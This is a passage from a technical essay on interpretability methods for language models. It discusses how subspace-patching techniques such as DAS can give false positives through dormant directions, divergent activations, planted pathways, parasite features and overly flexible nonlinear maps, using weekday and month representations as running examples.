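A swap can also produce the predicted answer without using the model's own mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It requires one direction that differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the output, and a second, dormant direction that would affect the output but doesn't vary on ordinary prompts.

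Write the coordinates along these directions as (−1, 0) for the original prompt and (1, 0) for the other. Swapping either coordinate alone leaves the output unchanged. But if the analyst swaps the part along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, the result is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Patching along a diagonal that combines an inert direction with a dormant one changes the output, because the difference in the inert direction activates the dormant one. DAS can learn such a diagonal because it is trained only to produce the right answer. Makelov and colleagues note that this illusion can also occur in subspaces with more than one dimension.

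Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a swap isn't necessarily unfaithful because it includes directions that later layers ignore. A model's real representation of a variable may lie at an angle to those directions, so the subspace that captures it will include some of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues report that Wu's group also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that they depend on the definition of causality. The two sides therefore disagree about both what counts as a faithful explanation and how often dormant pathways matter in practice.

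### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a patched activation divergent if it lies outside the natural activations for the class it is meant to represent. Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate b, and b is usually large when another coordinate, a, is large. One prompt gives (a, b) = (1, 1) and another gives (3, 3). Copying b from the first prompt into the second gives (3, 1), which no prompt produces. But b is still positive, so the output stays the same.

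Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. If a model uses only the angle to determine the weekday, a patched point at the wrong radius doesn't undermine the claim that this plane encodes the weekday, but it would undermine a claim about what the radius does.

Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. The paper's example is a small network with four inputs and three units, each of which outputs its sum if that is positive and zero otherwise:

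- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network's answer is "A" if the three outputs sum to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The analyst adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to turn B into A. The last row of the table is an extra case, the mean of the two A activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
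|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Mean of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Both patches give the intended answer, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. The second works through unit 1, which one of the natural A activations also uses. An analyst who checked only the answers would judge the two patches equally successful.

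The paper also shows that the effect disappears if the patched activation is moved to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, and concludes that divergence caused the effect. That conclusion doesn't follow, because for both patches the nearest mixture is the mean of A, which the network classifies as B. Moving the activation there therefore also cancels the patch that worked through an ordinary unit. The weekday circle has the same problem, because mixtures of the seven days fill its interior, including every chord and the centre.

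A hidden pathway can also have effects that the original test misses. In an extended network with a third answer, "C", and an input from the context, the first patch still gives "A" in some contexts. In others it gives "C", even though no unpatched activation gives "C" in those contexts.

The paper measured divergence for three methods in language models: adding a difference between means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping subspaces with a version of DAS that also learns the subspace's size. It used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud have to move, on average, to match another. For all three methods, patched activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This shows that divergence is common, but not that it is harmful, and the paper doesn't claim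 that the methods are invalid.

They then tried to reduce it by adding a penalty to DAS, called the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of the variables. If h* is this average and ĥ the patched activation, the penalty is

½|ĥ − h*|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*),

where the second term rewards pointing in the same direction. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version applied only to the relevant subspaces reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA above 99% in both cases. The subspaces it found also transferred better to classes left out of training.

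The penalty pulls activations toward an average, so its usefulness depends on where that average lies. The average for a single day is close to the circle. But if the analyst's variable were "working day or weekend", the target for a working day would be the average of Monday to Friday, which is well inside the circle, and the penalty would pull activations off the circle. The paper also cautions that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active.

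### Detecting the wrong mechanism

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful swaps used a hidden pathway. For the September 2026 study *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen therefore planted such pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The models' tasks were to choose "he" or "she" and to choose a singular or plural verb. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and could become active only when an intervention pushed later activations beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find which swaps depended on them.

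Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not work as a check for patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism. The researchers scored each check by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. The researchers suggest that a small change to the activation can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

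Their own test instead forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activity towards nearby natural activations before the test helped in some cases, but no version of the test was reliable in every case.

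That unsolved case resembles the problem with circles. After one coordinate is copied from Thursday into Monday, each coordinate has a value that some day has, but no day has that pair of values. Checking one coordinate at a time would miss the error.

Training made the problem worse. When DAS had access to pathways that drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them, depending on the model and type of pathway. On the verb task, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. This supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that optimisation will use such pathways if they are available and easy to use.

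The results for unmodified models are closer to Wu and colleagues' position. Among successful interventions of the standard kinds, at most 0.8% relied on neurons outside their usual range. When the researchers barred DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the strongest principal component, it still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these 2,232 successes showed this warning sign. The simplest explanation is that the real signal spans more directions than the researchers excluded. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the restricted successes on the verb task showed the warning sign.

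These low rates don't settle the dispute, because the check can miss patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism. In tests with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of such patches when they pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when they kept every neuron within range. The study didn't test weekdays, months or numbers.

### Natural-looking points with the wrong connection

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a false positive that can occur without a dormant direction. What they call a parasite feature combines two directions that the model may use separately, one that distinguishes two groups of inputs and one that changes the output. In a deliberately absurd example, they trained a linear map on Pythia-1B so that swapping the gender of a sentence's subject changed the following verb from singular to plural. English has no such rule, so the model had no reason to learn one.

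The arithmetic example is harder to dismiss because it tests a plausible hypothesis. If a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one, it should have an internal signal for the carry. "27 + 64" needs a carry and "18 + 11" doesn't, so copying the signal from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary one-dimensional DAS couldn't do this reliably, but a slightly more flexible map that could also stretch and skew one plane did.

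The researchers then tested points throughout that plane. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, the supposed carry signal, but the answer changed by ten along the perpendicular diagonal. Removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depended on it, although other parts of the network may have compensated. By contrast, for a genuine feature, whether a verb's subject is singular or plural, the natural activations already lay in the regions that produced the matching answers.

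Engels and colleagues ran a similar check with a grid over the weekday plane. They concluded that the angle at which a day naturally lies is also the angle that makes the model treat the input as that day. This result counts against a parasitic explanation of the circle, whereas a high IIA alone would not.

Parasite features also weaken the case for using naturalness as a test. Because the model uses the output direction on other inputs, a patched activation can fall in a region where the model's activations normally occur, though not for this prompt.

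### Why dropping linearity is no remedy

If a curved representation causes trouble for linear maps, an analyst might allow curved ones. DAS would then use a flexible, reversible function to convert the activation into new coordinates, swap some of those, and convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that without further limits, such a function can match any algorithm to any network under five assumptions:

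- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation exists that leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the function can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the function can compute the value that the algorithm would have computed and write it into one coordinate. After the swap, it converts the result into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. For "Two days from Monday is", one such function could appear to show that the model rotates around a circle, and another that it adds in base 10, both with an IIA of 100%.

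The paper also reports training such functions on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The IIA reached 100% even with randomly initialised Pythia models, which had learned nothing. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, which is a practical argument for keeping them.

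The theorem proves that a matching function exists, but training may not find one that works on new inputs. When the training and test sentences used different names, IIA was low on the test sentences. Testing on values left out of training is therefore a useful safeguard. Kantamneni and Tegmark held out a fifth of their numbers, but with only seven weekdays, far fewer values can be held out.

### Curve coordinates as a constraint

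Wurgaft and colleagues suggest a middle way, which is to fit a curve to natural activations and use position along it as the coordinate to swap. They argue that this constraint "helps rule out degenerate solutions" like those Sutter's group found, but they don't test this.

Fitting a curve only to activations probably rules out the lookup table. The flexible functions succeeded because training adjusted them until the network gave the desired answers, and a curve fitted only to activations isn't adjusted this way. In an untrained network, an analyst could still draw a smooth loop through the seven weekday centroids, but this would not make the network answer "Tuesday" at the Tuesday centroid. The lookup table is no longer ruled out if the analyst tries many curves and keeps the one with the best IIA.

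Patching along a curve requires choosing the order in which the curve joins the centroids. The seven centroids for days can be joined into a loop in 360 orders, not counting reversals and different starting points, and the twelve for months in about 20 million. A test that moves only from one centroid to another gives the same IIA for every order, because all the loops pass through the same centroids. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they could define positions along their curves because they already knew how the values were related, and that a method not needing this knowledge would apply much more widely.

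Moving along a natural curve can also produce evidence for the wrong algorithm. At layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, moving along the month curve changes the answer from one month to the next, as expected if the model rotated around the calendar circle. But Feucht and colleagues' swaps suggest that the model does ordinary addition about ten layers earlier. Wurgaft and colleagues note that all their experiments change the output directly, and they leave intermediate variables, which Sutter's theorem is about, to future work.

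Later work provides only indirect evidence. Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS in GPT-2 for pushing later activations away from their natural patterns. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove neurons out of range, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. When the researchers barred DAS from the genuine signal, the penalty made false successes rarer, but 92% to 100% of those that remained still used the planted pathways. The penalty therefore helped DAS find the right mechanism when it was available, but didn't reveal when it was missing.

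No published study seems to have repeated the test on untrained networks with curve coordinates. An analyst could fit a weekday curve in a trained and an untrained copy of the same model, fix both curves before looking at the answers, and compare the IIA. Testing the shape as well would require loops that visit the days in the wrong order, and points between the centroids, where the loops differ.
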